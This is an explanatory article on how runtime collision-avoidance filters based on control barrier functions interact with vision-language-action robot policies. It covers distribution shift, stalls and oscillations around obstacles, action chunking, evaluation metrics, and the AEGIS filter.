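# How runtime safety filters interfere with foundation-model robot policies, and what reduces the interference

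## What a robot foundation policy and a runtime safety filter each do

A robot foundation policy is a large neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into motion commands. It is pretrained on enough varied data to attempt many tasks. A prominent kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the sponge into the basket", and outputs movements of the robot's arm and gripper. A runtime safety filter is a much smaller program between the policy and the motors. It checks each command just before the robot carries it out and changes only the unsafe ones.

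Engineers combine the two because a VLA learns by imitation and gives no guarantee against collisions. A filter can provide one without retraining the policy, within the limits of its sensors and its model of the robot. But it also changes where the robot goes. After the filter pushes an arm aside or holds it back, the cameras may show scenes unlike those in the training data, and the policy may miss its target, stall, oscillate or repeat the unsafe command.

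### How a vision-language-action model learns and acts

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey, defines a VLA policy as a conditional probability distribution, πθ(a | o, l), which is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to an action a given the observations o and the instruction l. The network's visual encoder converts images into numerical features, its language model combines these with the instruction, and its action decoder turns the result into robot commands. Developers train the visual and language parts on internet data, then train the model on robot demonstrations, many of them recorded by a person steering the robot remotely.

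The demonstration stage usually uses behaviour cloning, which adjusts θ to maximise the average of log πθ(a | o, l) over recorded triples of observation, instruction and action, so that the model assigns high probability to what the demonstrator did. This objective has no term for collisions, so the model can learn to avoid obstacles only by imitation. If the demonstrators avoided obstacles, the model may do the same in similar scenes.

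A well-known example is π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025). It observes camera images and the robot's configuration, including its joint angles and gripper pose. It controls two arms, a wheeled base and a torso lift, sending new targets 50 times a second. Simple controllers drive the joints towards those targets without further trajectory planning or collision detection, so any obstacle avoidance has to come from the learned behaviour.

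The demonstrations used in training affect how a policy responds to a disturbance. For the last stage of training, Black and colleagues kept only successful robot episodes below a fixed length, which favours clean, efficient runs. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), which describes the predecessor model, had already observed that high-quality demonstrations contain few mistakes and so do not teach recovery from them. The team therefore pretrained that model on a broader, messier mixture that included corrections, before the final training on clean data. A VLA may thus have some ability to recover from a push, but it is hard to tell from the training recipe how much it has for a particular arm, task and obstacle.

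NVIDIA's GR00T models use a similar design for humanoid robots. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a vision-language module that interprets the scene and a second network that generates the movements. The model was trained on real robot runs, human videos and synthetic trajectories. *GR00T N1.5* (2025) kept this structure, froze the vision-language module during training and added an objective that aligns the model with features of future camera frames. NVIDIA has since released newer versions, beginning with *GR00T N1.6* (2025), but researchers still use N1.5 to study filters.

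π0.5 and GR00T each predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and generate it by flow matching. In training, the network receives a demonstrated chunk A blended with random noise ε in varying proportions, τA + (1 − τ)ε, and learns the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To generate a new chunk, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network computes a direction and the program moves the whole chunk a small way along it. π0.5 takes ten steps, and GR00T N1, whose chunks hold 16 actions, takes four.

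The robot often executes only part of a chunk before the model predicts again from a new image. The humanoid model in *ω-0* (2026) predicts 25 actions and executes 8. In *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a modified π0.5 predicts 10 actions and replans after 5. The original π0 predicted 50 actions. It executed 16 of them on arms running at 20 commands per second and 25 on robots running at 50 commands per second, so the robots moved for 0.8 and 0.5 seconds, respectively, without the policy taking in a new image.

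Executing actions in chunks affects any filter that acts on single commands. If the filter changes the third action of a chunk, the fourth and fifth are still based on an image taken before the correction, so they fit a path the robot has left. If the actions are relative displacements, the robot stays offset from that path for the rest of the chunk. If they are absolute target positions, the next command pulls the arm back towards the original path, and possibly towards the obstacle.

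### How a safety filter changes a command

In mathematical terms the filter is a function of two inputs. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, write it as an operator 𝕊 that takes the state s and the proposed action a and returns the executed action:

a′ = 𝕊(s, a)

When the proposed action a is safe, the filter's output a′ equals a. An intervention is a time step at which the two differ. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides the filter into a monitor that tests the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe, and a rule for overriding the proposed action when it fails the test. Some filters switch entirely to the fallback at the edge of the safe region. Others, including those most common on VLAs, change the proposed action as little as they can.

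These filters typically rely on a control barrier function (CBF). *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the approach on cruise control and lane keeping in cars, and Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the general theory. The designer picks a smooth function h of the robot's physical state x that is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For collision avoidance, h can be the distance between the gripper and the nearest obstacle. The safe set is then

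C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

and the aim is forward invariance, meaning that a robot that starts in C never leaves it.

A theorem that Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s gives a condition for this at the boundary: wherever h = 0, h must not be decreasing. A controller that applied the rule only there would let the robot approach at full speed and correct it at the last instant. Ames and colleagues use a condition that holds throughout the safe set:

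dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the obstacle, α(h) is large and h may fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks as the robot nears the obstacle and reaches zero at the boundary. If α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant, the condition implies that h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), which never becomes negative.

To turn this into a restriction on actions, the filter needs a model of how actions move the robot. The standard form is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)a, where f describes the motion that occurs without any command and g the effect of the command. By the chain rule,

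dh/dt = ∇h · [f(x) + g(x)a]

At any given moment x is fixed, so this expression is a constant plus a term linear in a. The safety condition therefore splits the space of possible actions along a flat boundary, with the permitted actions on one side. Among these the filter selects the one closest to the proposed action:

minimise ½‖a′ − a‖² subject to ∇h · [f(x) + g(x)a′] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints, and a computer can solve it in real time. With one constraint and no limits on the motors, there is even an explicit solution. Write w for the gradient of h with respect to the action, gᵀ∇h, and c for the remaining terms, ∇h · f + α(h). If w · a + c is non-negative, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise

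a′ = a − [(w · a + c) / ‖w‖²] w

The filter moves the command along w, the direction in which the action raises h fastest, just far enough to satisfy the condition.

For example, suppose a robot is 0.2 m from an obstacle and the policy commands 0.5 m/s straight at it. Let h be the remaining gap and α(h) = 2h. Moving at speed v shrinks the gap at the rate v, so dh/dt = −v, and the condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h) becomes −v ≥ −2 × 0.2, or v ≤ 0.4. The filter therefore sends 0.4 m/s, the permitted speed closest to the policy's command.

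The limit tightens as the robot approaches, to 0.2 m/s at a gap of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s at 0.05 m. If the policy keeps commanding 0.5 m/s, the gap falls to about 7 cm after half a second and just under 3 cm after a full second, but never closes completely. The filter first intervenes at 0.25 m, where 2h equals the commanded speed. With α(h) = 5h, it would not intervene until 0.1 m and would then slow the robot more abruptly. The choice of α therefore determines how early and how gently the filter interferes.

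If the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards a flat wall and also 0.1 m/s along it, the commanded direction is about 11 degrees from head-on. The filter cuts only the motion towards the wall, because the sideways motion leaves h unchanged. By the time the gap is 5 cm, the robot is moving at 0.1 m/s in both directions, which is 45 degrees from head-on. It has left the policy's proposed path, even though every correction was the smallest available.

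The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an action filter needs fresh estimates of the state, corrections that the robot can physically carry out, and a fallback for when no such correction exists. If a camera misplaces the obstacle, the filter gets the wrong h, and the quadratic program then enforces the wrong safe set. But Ames and colleagues prove that a controller that satisfies the condition also draws the robot back to the safe set if noise or modelling error has carried it slightly outside.

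The mathematics of CBFs applies directly to a VLA, because a VLA's output is already a motion command. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *VLSA* with AEGIS, which they describe as the first method to integrate CBFs into VLA models. The difficulty is how the filter then affects the policy.

### Why the smallest correction can still lead somewhere unfamiliar

The quadratic program minimises the change to the current action. It has no term for where the robot will be a second later, or for how well the policy performs from there. In the head-on example, the first correction is 0.1 m/s. If the policy issues 15 commands a second, this correction leaves the robot 7 mm from where the command would have put it. After a second of the same command, the robot has advanced 17 cm instead of the commanded 50 cm. Small corrections add up, and each one changes the state from which the policy proposes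 its next action.

Huang and colleagues express the problem with two pairs of distributions. Let ρ(a | s) be the distribution of actions that demonstrators took in state s, and ρₛ(a | s) the distribution of actions that the robot executes once the filter has acted. Wherever the filter intervenes, these can differ. Since actions determine later states, the difference spreads. Let p₀(s) be the distribution of states in the demonstrations and pₛ(s) the distribution of states that the robot visits with the filter running. The filter-induced distribution shift is the statement that

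pₛ(s) ≉ p₀(s)

Behaviour cloning keeps the policy's average error small over p₀, the distribution of states in training, but completing the task safely depends on its error over pₛ, the distribution of states under the filter. If no state is more than K times as likely under pₛ as under p₀, the average error under the filter is at most K times the training error. However, a filter can hold an arm beside an obstacle in a posture that no demonstrator adopted. p₀ is zero for that posture, so no finite K exists and a low training error puts no limit on the policy's error there.

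A developer also cannot simply sample pₛ in advance and train on it, because pₛ depends on the policy, the filter and the surroundings. It changes whenever any of them changes, including when the policy is retrained.

When a policy trained by imitation makes an error, it can reach unfamiliar observations that lead to further errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical analysis of this compounding. It considers a policy that errs with probability ε in states drawn from the expert's own runs. Over a task of T steps, with a penalty of at most 1 per step, the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Without compounding, the excess would be closer to Tε.

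*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why error can grow with the square of the task length, using a worst case in which the policy never recovers from its first mistake. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per step and a task of 100 steps, isolated errors would ruin 0.1 steps on average. If the first error also ruins every step that follows, the average rises to about 5 steps, roughly fifty times as many.

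Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states the policy reaches, adds these examples to the data and retrains. The resulting policy's total error grows only in proportion to T when an expert could undo a wrong action within a few steps. Action chunks are another response to compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a common argument for executing many actions per prediction, which is that fewer predictions give the policy fewer chances to react badly to an unfamiliar image.

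Robot actions are continuous quantities, and for such actions Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system naturally damps disturbances. In their simulations, a policy that generates actions by removing noise from random samples did better than plain behaviour cloning, and executing actions in chunks of 4 or 8 helped further. They also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids this exponential growth if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out over the states around the expert's path.

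None of these theorems covers a filtered robot. In the classical account, a policy leaves the states covered by its demonstrations only after making a mistake, but a filter can push it out of them without one. Suppose a policy reproduces its demonstrator perfectly (ε = 0), and someone then puts a box on the demonstrated path. The bound T²ε is zero, so the policy should perform as well as the demonstrator, but only when it acts alone in the conditions of the demonstrations. That guarantee no longer applies once the filter intervenes to avoid the box. The theory makes it plausible that such departures seriously hurt performance, but experiments are needed to measure the effect on a given VLA.

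A shift does not always end in failure. The filter may act only briefly, and the policy's training may include corrections that happen to suit the new state. Huang and colleagues stress that safety and success need not conflict when the task has a solution inside the safe set. The conflict arises when the policy cannot find that solution from the state the filter has left it in.

### How experiments measure safety and success

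Researchers test a filtered policy by running it many times and scoring each run, or rollout. The success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task. The collision rate is the share with at least one collision, though some papers report the share without collisions and call it "safety" or "collision avoidance". The safe success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task with no safety violation.

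Neither the task success rate nor the collision rate is enough to judge a robot policy, because a robot can complete a task while colliding, or avoid collisions by not moving. Huang and colleagues tested a robot arm on closing a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. GR00T N1.5, trained on ordinary demonstrations and run without a filter, closed the drawer in 70 percent of rollouts but collided in every rollout. π0.5, trained on the same kind of data and run with a filter, never collided but closed the drawer in only 5 percent. The rates of safe success, meaning the drawer was closed without a collision, were therefore 0 percent for GR00T N1.5 and 5 percent for π0.5.

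Researchers can't calculate the safe success rate from the success rate and the collision-free rate alone, so they have to count the rollouts that both succeed and avoid collisions. If a policy succeeds in 70 percent of rollouts and avoids collisions in 60 percent, its safe success rate could be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent. It is 60 percent if every collision-free rollout succeeds, and 30 percent if every rollout with a collision succeeds.

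Definitions also vary between papers. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, a collision does not end the episode, so their task success rate can include runs in which the robot hit something. They report the collision avoidance rate separately, along with the average number of time steps per episode, which rises when a robot stalls or runs out of time. Huang and colleagues add a progress score that gives partial credit for milestones such as reaching the drawer or touching it. This helps distinguish a policy that fails at the final push from one that never gets near the drawer.

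The samples are also small, so the results should be read with caution. Huang and colleagues ran 20 rollouts per condition, so their 5 percent is a single success. A 95 percent confidence interval around one success in 20 runs from almost zero to about 25 percent. Differences of five or ten points in such tests could easily be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a jump from 5 to 75 percent.

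The intervention rate, the share of time steps at which the filter changes the proposed action, measures how much the filter interferes. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters by the filter-inactive set, the states where a filter leaves the command unchanged. In the head-on example with a command of 0.5 m/s, that set is every position at least 0.25 m from the obstacle. For a given policy, a filter with a larger inactive set has fewer occasions to intervene.

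The intervention rate is hard to interpret without the size of the corrections and the safe success rate. It can be low because the policy avoids obstacles unaided or because it never approaches the task. A high rate may come from one long, useful detour, or from a robot that stands in front of an obstacle while the filter cuts the same command at every step. The rate also gives a correction of one millimetre per second the same weight as a full stop.

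## How a correction becomes a stall, an oscillation or a run of interventions

A filtered robot can get stuck even when its policy reacts sensibly to every state it meets. The simple model below illustrates how this can happen, using a point robot, a round obstacle and invented numbers.

### A robot in front of a disc

The robot moves in a plane, and its goal lies directly behind a disc of radius r = 0.1 m. The policy commands a forward speed v of 0.5 m/s. All the demonstrations ran straight to the goal with no disc in the way, so when the robot is a distance y to one side of the centre line, the policy also commands a sideways speed of κy back towards it. The constant κ (kappa) measures how strongly the policy returns to the path it learned. With κ = 6 per second, an offset of 1 cm produces a sideways command of 6 cm/s.

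Suppose the robot has crept up to the front edge of the disc. At the edge, as at a flat wall, the filter removes only the part of the command that points into the obstacle. If the robot is exactly on the centre line, the whole command points into the disc and nothing is left. If it is slightly to one side, the edge slopes away from it, and the filtered forward command carries it outwards at about (v/r)y. The policy meanwhile steers it back at κy. The two effects add up to

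dy/dt ≈ (v/r − κ)y

With these numbers, v/r is 5 per second. If κ is below 5, the offset grows and the robot slides round the disc. If κ is above 5, the offset shrinks and the robot settles at the front of the disc, where the policy keeps commanding 0.5 m/s forwards and the filter keeps cancelling it. At 15 commands per second, this stall is also a run of 15 interventions per second.

A robot that gets around the obstacle may still lose time first. With κ = 4 and a starting offset of 1 mm, it takes almost four seconds to move 5 cm to the side. A policy that ignored the offset (κ = 0) would take about 0.8 seconds.

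A stall is also more likely when the ratio v/r is small. Doubling the disc's radius or halving the speed halves the outward push. In front of a flat wall there is no outward push, so any tendency to return to the centre line is enough to cause a stall. A policy that imitates its straight demonstrations more faithfully has a larger κ, which helps in open space but makes a stall in front of an obstacle more likely.

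The equation for y is a linear approximation for small offsets. The exact motion along the edge is easier to write with the angle θ between the robot and the front of the disc, seen from the disc's centre, so that y = r sin θ:

dθ/dt = sin θ · (v/r − κ cos θ)

For small θ this reduces to the approximation. As θ grows, cos θ falls and the policy's pull towards the centre line has less effect along the edge. With κ = 6 the two effects balance at cos θ = 5/6, which is 34 degrees, or 5.5 cm from the centre line. A robot that touches the disc closer to the centre line than this slides back to the front and stalls, while one that touches it further out gets round. The trap extends 2 cm on each side of the centre line for κ = 5.1 and 8.7 cm for κ = 10. Small random variations in the policy's commands will not free a robot from the middle of a trap several centimetres wide.

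### Holding a command for the length of a chunk

So far the policy has reacted to each new position at once. Now let it hold its sideways command for a time T before looking again, as a robot does while it executes an action chunk. If the offset is y₀ when the policy looks, the sideways command stays at κy₀ while the filter's push follows the changing offset. With a = v/r, the motion during the hold obeys dy/dt = ay − κy₀, and the offset at the end is

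y(T) = e^(aT)·y₀ − κy₀·(e^(aT) − 1)/a

For κ = 6 and a = 5, each hold multiplies the offset by 1.2 − 0.2e^(5T). The table is for a robot that starts 5 mm from the centre line. The last column uses the exact motion along the edge.

| Hold time T | Offset multiplied by | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.87 | drifts to the front of the disc and stalls |
| 0.4 s | −0.28 | crosses the centre line in shrinking swings, then stalls |
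| 0.5 s | −1.24 | swings more and more widely, up to about 2 cm on each side |
| 0.8 s | −9.7 | swings 4.5 cm to the other side, then gets past the disc on the next swing |

The negative numbers come from overshooting. A long hold carries the robot across the centre line, and after that the old sideways command and the filter push it in the same direction. In the linear model, the swings grow once e^(aT) exceeds (κ + a)/(κ − a). The threshold is a hold of 0.48 seconds for κ = 6 and 0.22 seconds for κ = 10, so the swings start growing at shorter holds when the policy steers back harder. π0 executed chunks for 0.5 and 0.8 seconds before taking a new observation, which is in the range where this model oscillates.

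For T = 0.5 s, the exact motion settles into a steady oscillation with a period of one second, because the curvature of the disc weakens the overshoot as the swings widen. The robot stays in front of the disc, and the filter intervenes throughout. The linear model wrongly predicts that the swings grow without limit.

The outcome depends on a chunk's contents as well as its length. In a real chunk, the sideways command usually varies. Suppose the chunk contains the whole return to the centre line that the policy would make in open space, with a sideways command that fades as e^(−κt). The multiplier is then (a·e^(aT) + κ·e^(−κT))/(a + κ), which for κ = 6 is about 1.05 at T = 0.1 s and 5.6 at T = 0.5 s. Both values are larger than 1, so the robot slides out on the side where it started. The filter keeps pushing as the planned return fades, so the long chunk frees the robot. If the chunk instead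 contains absolute positions on the centre line, the motor controller keeps pulling the robot back during the chunk, and the stall returns.

Filtered robots can also oscillate much faster than this. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes chattering, in which the command alternates between the controller's input and the filter's correction. The correction moves the robot back from the boundary, and the controller approaches it again within a few time steps. These rapid changes can cause a violation, because the model behind the safety guarantee may be inaccurate for such abrupt inputs. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) adds a cause that the disc model leaves out. A computer runs the filter at intervals and checks the command only at the start of each one, so a large correction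 can overshoot before the next check. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) reports violent oscillations in a humanoid whose controller and filter persistently opposed each other because the reference motion led its hand into an obstacle.

### What control theory proves about stalls and cycles

Control theorists call a stall an undesired equilibrium, a state other than the goal where the filtered system stays put. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) work out when such states exist. They assume that the unfiltered controller reaches the goal from every starting point and that its command varies continuously with the state. They also assume that the goal lies strictly inside the safe set and that some command always satisfies the safety condition with some margin.

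Under these assumptions, undesired equilibria can lie only on the boundary of the safe set. For a point robot with the standard filter, they are the boundary points where the controller commands motion straight into the obstacle. The disc has one such point at its front. When κ is above 5, it has two more, one on each side of the front point. At κ = 6, each is 34 degrees from the front point.

The points where a robot stalls do not depend on the function α, which sets how early the filter starts to slow the robot, or on which valid barrier function h the designer chose for the same safe set. Changing α affects only how fast the robot approaches the boundary, not whether a stall point attracts nearby robots. Making the filter gentler or more abrupt therefore cannot free a robot stuck in front of an obstacle.

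For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, Mestres and colleagues also find that there is always one more saddle than there are stable equilibria, so the total is odd, provided every equilibrium is one or the other. A saddle attracts robots along one line and repels them in every other direction. When κ is below 5, the disc has a single saddle at the front, which only a robot exactly on the centre line would reach. When κ is above 5, it has a stable equilibrium between two saddles.

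Any continuous safe controller leaves at least one saddle point. The robot passes the obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, and if it starts on the boundary between them, it stalls at the saddle. A single saddle does little harm, since the robot still reaches the goal from almost every starting point.

Their formula for circular obstacles gives the same threshold as the disc model. It covers linear controllers, whose commanded speed grows with the distance to the goal. If the goal is 0.4 m behind the disc's centre and the forward speed is 1 per second times the remaining distance, the speed at the front of the disc is again 0.5 m/s. The stall is then stable when (κ − 1) × 0.1 > 0.4, or κ > 5.

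The same example shows why tests in open space can mislead. Without a filter, this controller closes the forward distance at a rate of 1 per second and the sideways offset at 6 per second. If the two rates are swapped, the controller no longer stalls at the disc, because it now drives forwards strongly and corrects the sideways offset weakly. More generally, Mestres and colleagues prove that for any two such rates, some linear controllers with those rates have a stable stall and others have only a saddle.

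Retuning the controller can therefore help. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. They simulate a filtered point robot from many starting points and adjust the controller and filter together so that the robot ends near the goal. In one test with a single disc-shaped obstacle, the initial controller had a stable stall on the disc's edge. After training, every simulated run reached the goal, and the paths suggested that a single unstable equilibrium remained, which is the best possible result. With five elliptical obstacles in a box, training turned three stable stalls into unstable ones. The method also adjusts α, but α cannot remove a stall, so the improvement must come from the controller and from how the filter weighs corrections in different directions.

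This approach fails for some obstacles. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a U-shaped obstacle, whose closed side faces the goal, and a system with fewer inputs than states. For every linear controller that would reach the goal without the filter, adding the filter creates a stable stall point inside the U. A nonlinear controller might still escape, and a robot that could plan a detour would not need to rely on local steering.

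A robot can also stay safe but keep moving forever without converging. In the plane, a sufficiently steep linear α rules out limit cycles, which are closed paths that the system repeats forever. The steady swing in front of the disc can still occur because the theorem covers controllers that respond to the current position, whereas a held command depends on where the robot was at the policy's last observation.

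In three dimensions, the protection disappears even without action chunks. Mestres and colleagues give an example in which a robot can circle forever on the surface of a spherical obstacle, whatever the choice of h and α. They also show that some systems with fewer inputs than states run away indefinitely while staying safe. A steep enough α prevents this runaway motion when the obstacle is bounded.

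*Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) determines which starting points lead to recovery in the simplest such case, a system with two state variables, one input and one straight limit. Recovery depends on how the system moves while the filter holds it at the limit. If that motion settles on its own, the system returns to its target from every starting point. If the motion diverges, the system can recover only from a limited region, even though it is stable without the filter.

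In one example, a car's filter keeps the sideslip angle, the angle between where the car points and where it travels, below 2 degrees on one side. Below 12.9 m/s the car always recovers. At 30 m/s, starting from zero sideslip, it recovers only if it is turning at a rate between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range the filter still enforces the limit, but it steers harder and harder and the car turns faster and faster.

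Kiss and colleagues also simulate a system with three state variables that is stable both when the filter is off and when it acts continuously, but switching between the two modes produces an oscillation. Almost every starting point they tried led to this oscillation, except for a narrow region around the target.

A VLA violates several assumptions of these theorems. It does not reach its goal from every state, its commands depend on images and random noise, and it executes actions in chunks. The theorems therefore cannot predict how often a filtered VLA will stall. But the geometry that causes a stall can arise without linear control. If a policy keeps commanding motion straight into an obstacle and steers back whenever the filter moves the robot aside, the robot will stay where it is.

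### What happens to an error after it enters

The value of κ for a real policy has to be measured, and it depends on whether the policy brings the robot back after something displaces it. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested this without a filter on twelve simulated manipulation tasks, ranging from lifting a cube to hanging a tool and opening kitchen drawers. The policies were small diffusion policies, each trained for one task, and the VLA GR00T N1.5, which ran the four kitchen tasks. Two of the twelve tasks had no trained policy and contributed only recorded demonstrations.

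At each tested state, the study added random noise to the translation part of one action, matching the size of the policy's typical prediction error. It then compared eight disturbed runs with undisturbed ones under two conditions, replay and replanning. In replay, the robot carried out the remaining actions unchanged. In replanning, the policy received a new observation and replanned at every step, using the same random draws in the disturbed and undisturbed runs so that any difference came from the injected error.

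For each state, Goyal fitted a rate λ at which the gap between the runs grew or shrank exponentially, usually over 24 steps. A state counted as unstable if the gap clearly grew and as stable if it clearly shrank. States with a small or statistically uncertain rate formed a middle group. These are some of the results for replay, in percent of states:

| Task and source of the actions | Stable / middle / unstable over 24 steps | Stable / middle / unstable over 8 steps |
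|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube, demonstrations | 0.0 / 78.9 / 21.1 | 0.0 / 30.3 / 69.7 |
| Hanging a tool, demonstrations | 1.4 / 67.4 / 31.3 | 1.2 / 33.2 / 65.6 |
| Making coffee, demonstrations | 5.5 / 76.1 / 18.4 | 5.2 / 52.8 / 42.0 |
| Opening a drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 4.6 / 81.9 / 13.5 | 2.2 / 21.8 / 76.0 |

Errors rarely shrank by themselves. The unstable share depends heavily on the window because the gap typically opened in the first few steps and then levelled off. A short window covers mostly the rise, while a long one averages it with the flat part. The unstable share also depends on the cut-off between the groups. The paper defines this as a doubling over the window, but its published quartiles fit a fixed growth rate of about 4 percent per step for both windows. The low stable share is more robust because it hardly changes with the window.

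Replanning did not bring the robot back either. It often stopped an error from growing, but only 3 to 88 states per task counted as stable under replanning, while hundreds did not. In almost no states did an error grow under replay but shrink under replanning. Goyal concludes that developers should train recovery explicitly, by exposing policies to disturbances and the actions that correct them.

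Whether a constant gap causes a failure depends on the task. A robot can still lift a cube along a path 1 cm to the side of the original, but the same offset can ruin an insertion. The study measured the distance between runs and did not test how the injected errors affected task success.

The injected errors and a filter's corrections both displace the robot from outside the policy, but they differ in most other respects. The injected noise had a random direction, affected a single action and matched the policy's ordinary mistakes in size. A filter pushes the robot away from an obstacle at every step while the policy steers towards it, and can cancel the whole command. Its pushes therefore add up, whereas random pushes partly offset each other.

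The obstacle also remains after the correction, so returning to the original path, which is the best behaviour in Goyal's test, causes the stall in front of the disc. A policy that does not return, like most of those in the study, may slide round the obstacle more easily but then miss the target on the far side because it stays offset from the original path. Goyal's results are therefore better evidence of how policies recover after a filter has stopped intervening than of how they behave while it is active.

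They also give no general reason to prefer short chunks. *PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how many of π0.5's 50 predicted actions the robot executed before replanning, again without a filter. Across 50 simulated two-armed tasks, average success was 48.8 percent with 5 actions, 57.8 percent with 25 and 53.4 percent with all 50. For putting bottles away, success was 0.3 percent with 5 actions and 79.3 percent with 25. For ringing a bell, success peaked at about 6 actions, fell by nearly 40 points at around 25 and recovered at around 35.

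Nie and colleagues then varied the number of actions executed before replanning, so that the policy replanned where the predicted motion slowed down, as it often does near a grasp or a release. This raised average success to 64.2 percent. Shortening every chunk so that the policy responds to a filter's corrections sooner could therefore do more harm than good. A filter might instead trigger a new prediction only when it intervenes, but these experiments did not test that.

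Larger, persistent disturbances more closely resemble what a filter does. In *CALVIN-MAX*, Pakdamansavoji (2026) changed the simulated scene while the robot carried out one of a series of five instructions, for example by moving the target or putting an obstacle in the robot's path. Averaged over eight kinds of change, the success rate on the affected instruction fell by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points for each of ten policies, including π0.5.

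For physical changes, including pushes on the arm, it made no detectable difference whether the change came during the motion or was in place when the instruction began. The estimated difference was −0.6 points (95 percent interval −2.2 to 0.9). This does not show that outdated chunks are harmless, because progress made before the change may have offset the harm from actions planned before it. But the result is consistent with the finding from LIBERO-MAX, an earlier benchmark that Pakdamansavoji cites, that looking at the scene more often did not remove the loss.

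The change also made policies less likely to complete the next instruction. The drop was 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points, even among cases in which the policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change.

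## AEGIS: a collision filter on a vision-language-action model

AEGIS is a CBF filter that can be added to an existing VLA without retraining. Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University published it in December 2025. In their simulated tests, the filter prevented most collisions and raised the average success rate, because collisions also make tasks fail, but the success rate fell on the longest tasks. They also gave the first account of a filtered VLA getting past an obstacle safely and then failing because it had ended up somewhere unfamiliar.

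A CBF needs the obstacle's position and the space it occupies, and a VLA outputs neither. The filter also needs a way to tell which objects are obstacles. A robot told to put a bowl on a plate must touch the bowl but stay clear of the wine bottle beside it, and their shapes alone do not indicate which one to avoid. AEGIS gets this information from separate perception programs.

### From an instruction to an ellipsoid

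First, AEGIS gives a general-purpose vision-language model the instruction and a colour image of the scene, and prompts it to name the single most critical obstacle other than the robot. The name must be short and include colour and type, such as "red milk carton". GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, then searches the image for the named object. It proposes several rectangles, and AEGIS keeps the one with the highest confidence score.

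Depth cameras turn the rectangle into a set of points in space. For a pixel at (u, v) whose surface is at depth d, the position is

p = T(d · K⁻¹(u, v, 1)ᵀ)

where the matrix K describes the camera's optics and T converts the camera's coordinates into those of the room. A second depth camera, behind the scene, adds points on the far side of the obstacle. The program then discards points outside the workspace, removes the 20 percent of points farthest from the centre of the set and keeps the largest remaining cluster.

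This cleaning removes stray measurements but can cut off real parts of the obstacle. If the points lie evenly along a 20 cm rod, removing the farthest 20 percent takes 2 cm off each end.

The last step fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. An ellipsoid is easy to compute with but fits many household objects loosely. The smallest one around a box has 2.7 times the box's volume, and for a box 10 cm wide it bulges 3.7 cm beyond the middle of each side. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper and moves with it. In the first version of AEGIS, this ellipsoid extended 6, 12 and 11 cm from its centre along its three axes. The filter may therefore keep the gripper out of several centimetres of free space, which matters most when the target is right beside the obstacle.

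The obstacle's ellipsoid also stays where it was at the start of the episode. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Model Already Knows* that the models that identify obstacles are too slow to run at every step, so filters of this kind run them once per episode. If something moves the obstacle, the filter still keeps the robot away from the old position.

### The distance between two ellipsoids

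AEGIS measures the gap between the ellipsoids with a flat plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. Let n be the unit vector perpendicular to the plane, pointing towards the obstacle, and let p_g and p_o be the centres of the gripper's and the obstacle's ellipsoids. The barrier function in the paper simplifies to

h = n · (p_o − p_g) − r_o(n) − r_g(n)

Here r_o(n) and r_g(n) are the distances that the two ellipsoids extend from their centres in the direction n. If h is positive, the plane separates the ellipsoids, so they can't be touching.

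If two balls with radii of 8 and 12 cm have centres 30 cm apart, and n points from one centre to the other, h is 30 − 8 − 12 = 10 cm, the true gap. If n is 30 degrees off, the first term falls to 26 cm and h to 6 cm. A badly chosen plane therefore underestimates the gap, which is safe but makes the filter intervene too early. The largest h over all directions is the true distance between the ellipsoids, so AEGIS treats the direction of the plane as an extra variable and adjusts it as the robot moves.

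The filter corrects actions by solving the quadratic program described earlier with this h. An action consists of a velocity, a rate of rotation and a gripper command. Rotation gives the filter a second way to avoid a collision, because turning the gripper's narrow side towards the obstacle reduces r_g(n).

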